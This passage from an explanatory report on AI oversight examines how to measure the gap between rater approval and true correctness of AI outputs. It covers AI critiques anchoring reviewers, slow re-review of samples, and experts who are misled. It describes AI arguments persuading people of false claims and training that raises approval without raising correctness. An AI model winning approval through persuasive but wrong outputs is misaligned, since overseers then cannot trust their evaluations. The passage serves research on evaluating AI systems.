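More recent studies are small. In *ExCritique* (2026), people using a visual tool to review AI-written explanations found more faulty ones in a short session than people using a simpler tool. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading an AI-written critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but they are what we would expect if the critique had anchored everyone to the same view. Studies of this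 kind should therefore include criticisms of outputs known to be good, to measure how often confident but mistaken criticism makes people reject good outputs.

### Repeating some judgments with more time

A developer with thousands of quick verdicts can have a random sample judged again more slowly and use the difference to estimate the error in the rest. Bowman and colleagues' figures for QuALITY suggest how much extra time can matter. A group with five minutes per question reached 50% accuracy by weighted vote, while the published estimate for untimed readers is 94%.

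Suppose raters spend three minutes on each of 1,000 answers, accepting 700 and rejecting 300. The developer draws 100 answers at random from each pile and gives them to new reviewers, who have an hour per answer and don't know the first verdict. They reject 30 of the 100 accepted answers and accept 10 of the 100 rejected ones. Scaling up to the full piles gives:

| | Right on slow review | Wrong on slow review | Total |
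|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in three minutes | 490 | 210 | 700 |
| Rejected in three minutes | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Approval is 70% and estimated correctness is 52%, so the gap is 18 points, with a 95% margin of about 6 or 7 points either way. The quick raters accept 210 of the 480 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 44%, and reject 30 of the 520 right ones, a false-negative rate of 6%. The slow reviews take 200 hours instead of the 1,000 needed to review every answer. If the developer had re-checked only accepted answers, it would have missed the 30 right answers among the rejected ones and estimated the gap at 21 points.

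People are inconsistent, so some verdicts would change on a second look even without more time. Judging another sample a second time, still at three minutes, would show how much of the difference comes from the extra time.

The calculation also assumes that the slow reviewers are right. If they catch only two-thirds of the wrong answers among those first accepted, then 45 of the 100 are wrong, not 30. Correctness is then 41.5% and the true gap is 28.5 points. Extra time helps most when the evidence is in front of the reviewer, as in a long story, and less when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to use it. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent 50 minutes per program and still missed many planted bugs, partly because they didn't know the Python libraries involved.

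### When the better evaluator is misled too

Experts, slow reviewers and evaluators with criticisms may all be taken in by whatever misled the quick raters. With experts as the standard,

measured gap = lay approval − expert approval = true gap − (expert approval − correctness)

The last bracket is the experts' own gap, which can't be measured without an answer key. Suppose training raises lay approval from 60% to 75% while correctness stays at 50%, as in the invented case of 200 answers. If expert approval rises from 52% to 62%, the measured gap between lay and expert approval grows from 8 points to 13, although the true gap between lay approval and correctness grows from 10 to 25. The expert ratings would also show a 10-point improvement in quality, although correctness did not change.

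Experts can agree and still be wrong. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 specialists in improving websites predicted the winners of 50 A/B tests, in which real visitors had seen one of two versions of a page. The specialists agreed well beyond chance (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.53), but only 48.5% of their predictions were right. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right, and the predictions they were most confident about were no more accurate. Their answers were so similar that together they provided about as much information as 1.8 independent experts. The accuracy figure is imprecise because there were only 50 tests, and predicting visitors' behavior may be harder than spotting a mistake in a contract. The researchers could detect the specialists' mistakes only because they had the real outcomes. Such outcomes can serve as an answer key wherever someone can wait for them.

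Knowledge seems to protect people somewhat from false AI arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their initial answer. Arguments for a falsehood were relatively less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth. An expert should therefore be a better check on familiar questions than on new ones. But confidence alone is a poor guide to which questions are familiar, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

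Researchers can estimate the gap for expert evaluators by mixing in similar tasks that have an answer key, although the experts may do worse on the tasks without one. They can also ask experts to write down their own answer before seeing the model's, which worked for Zhou's model judges. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants did something similar on their own, asking the model for separate facts and definitions before asking about the whole question. One wrote that this avoided being "primed into believing false answers".
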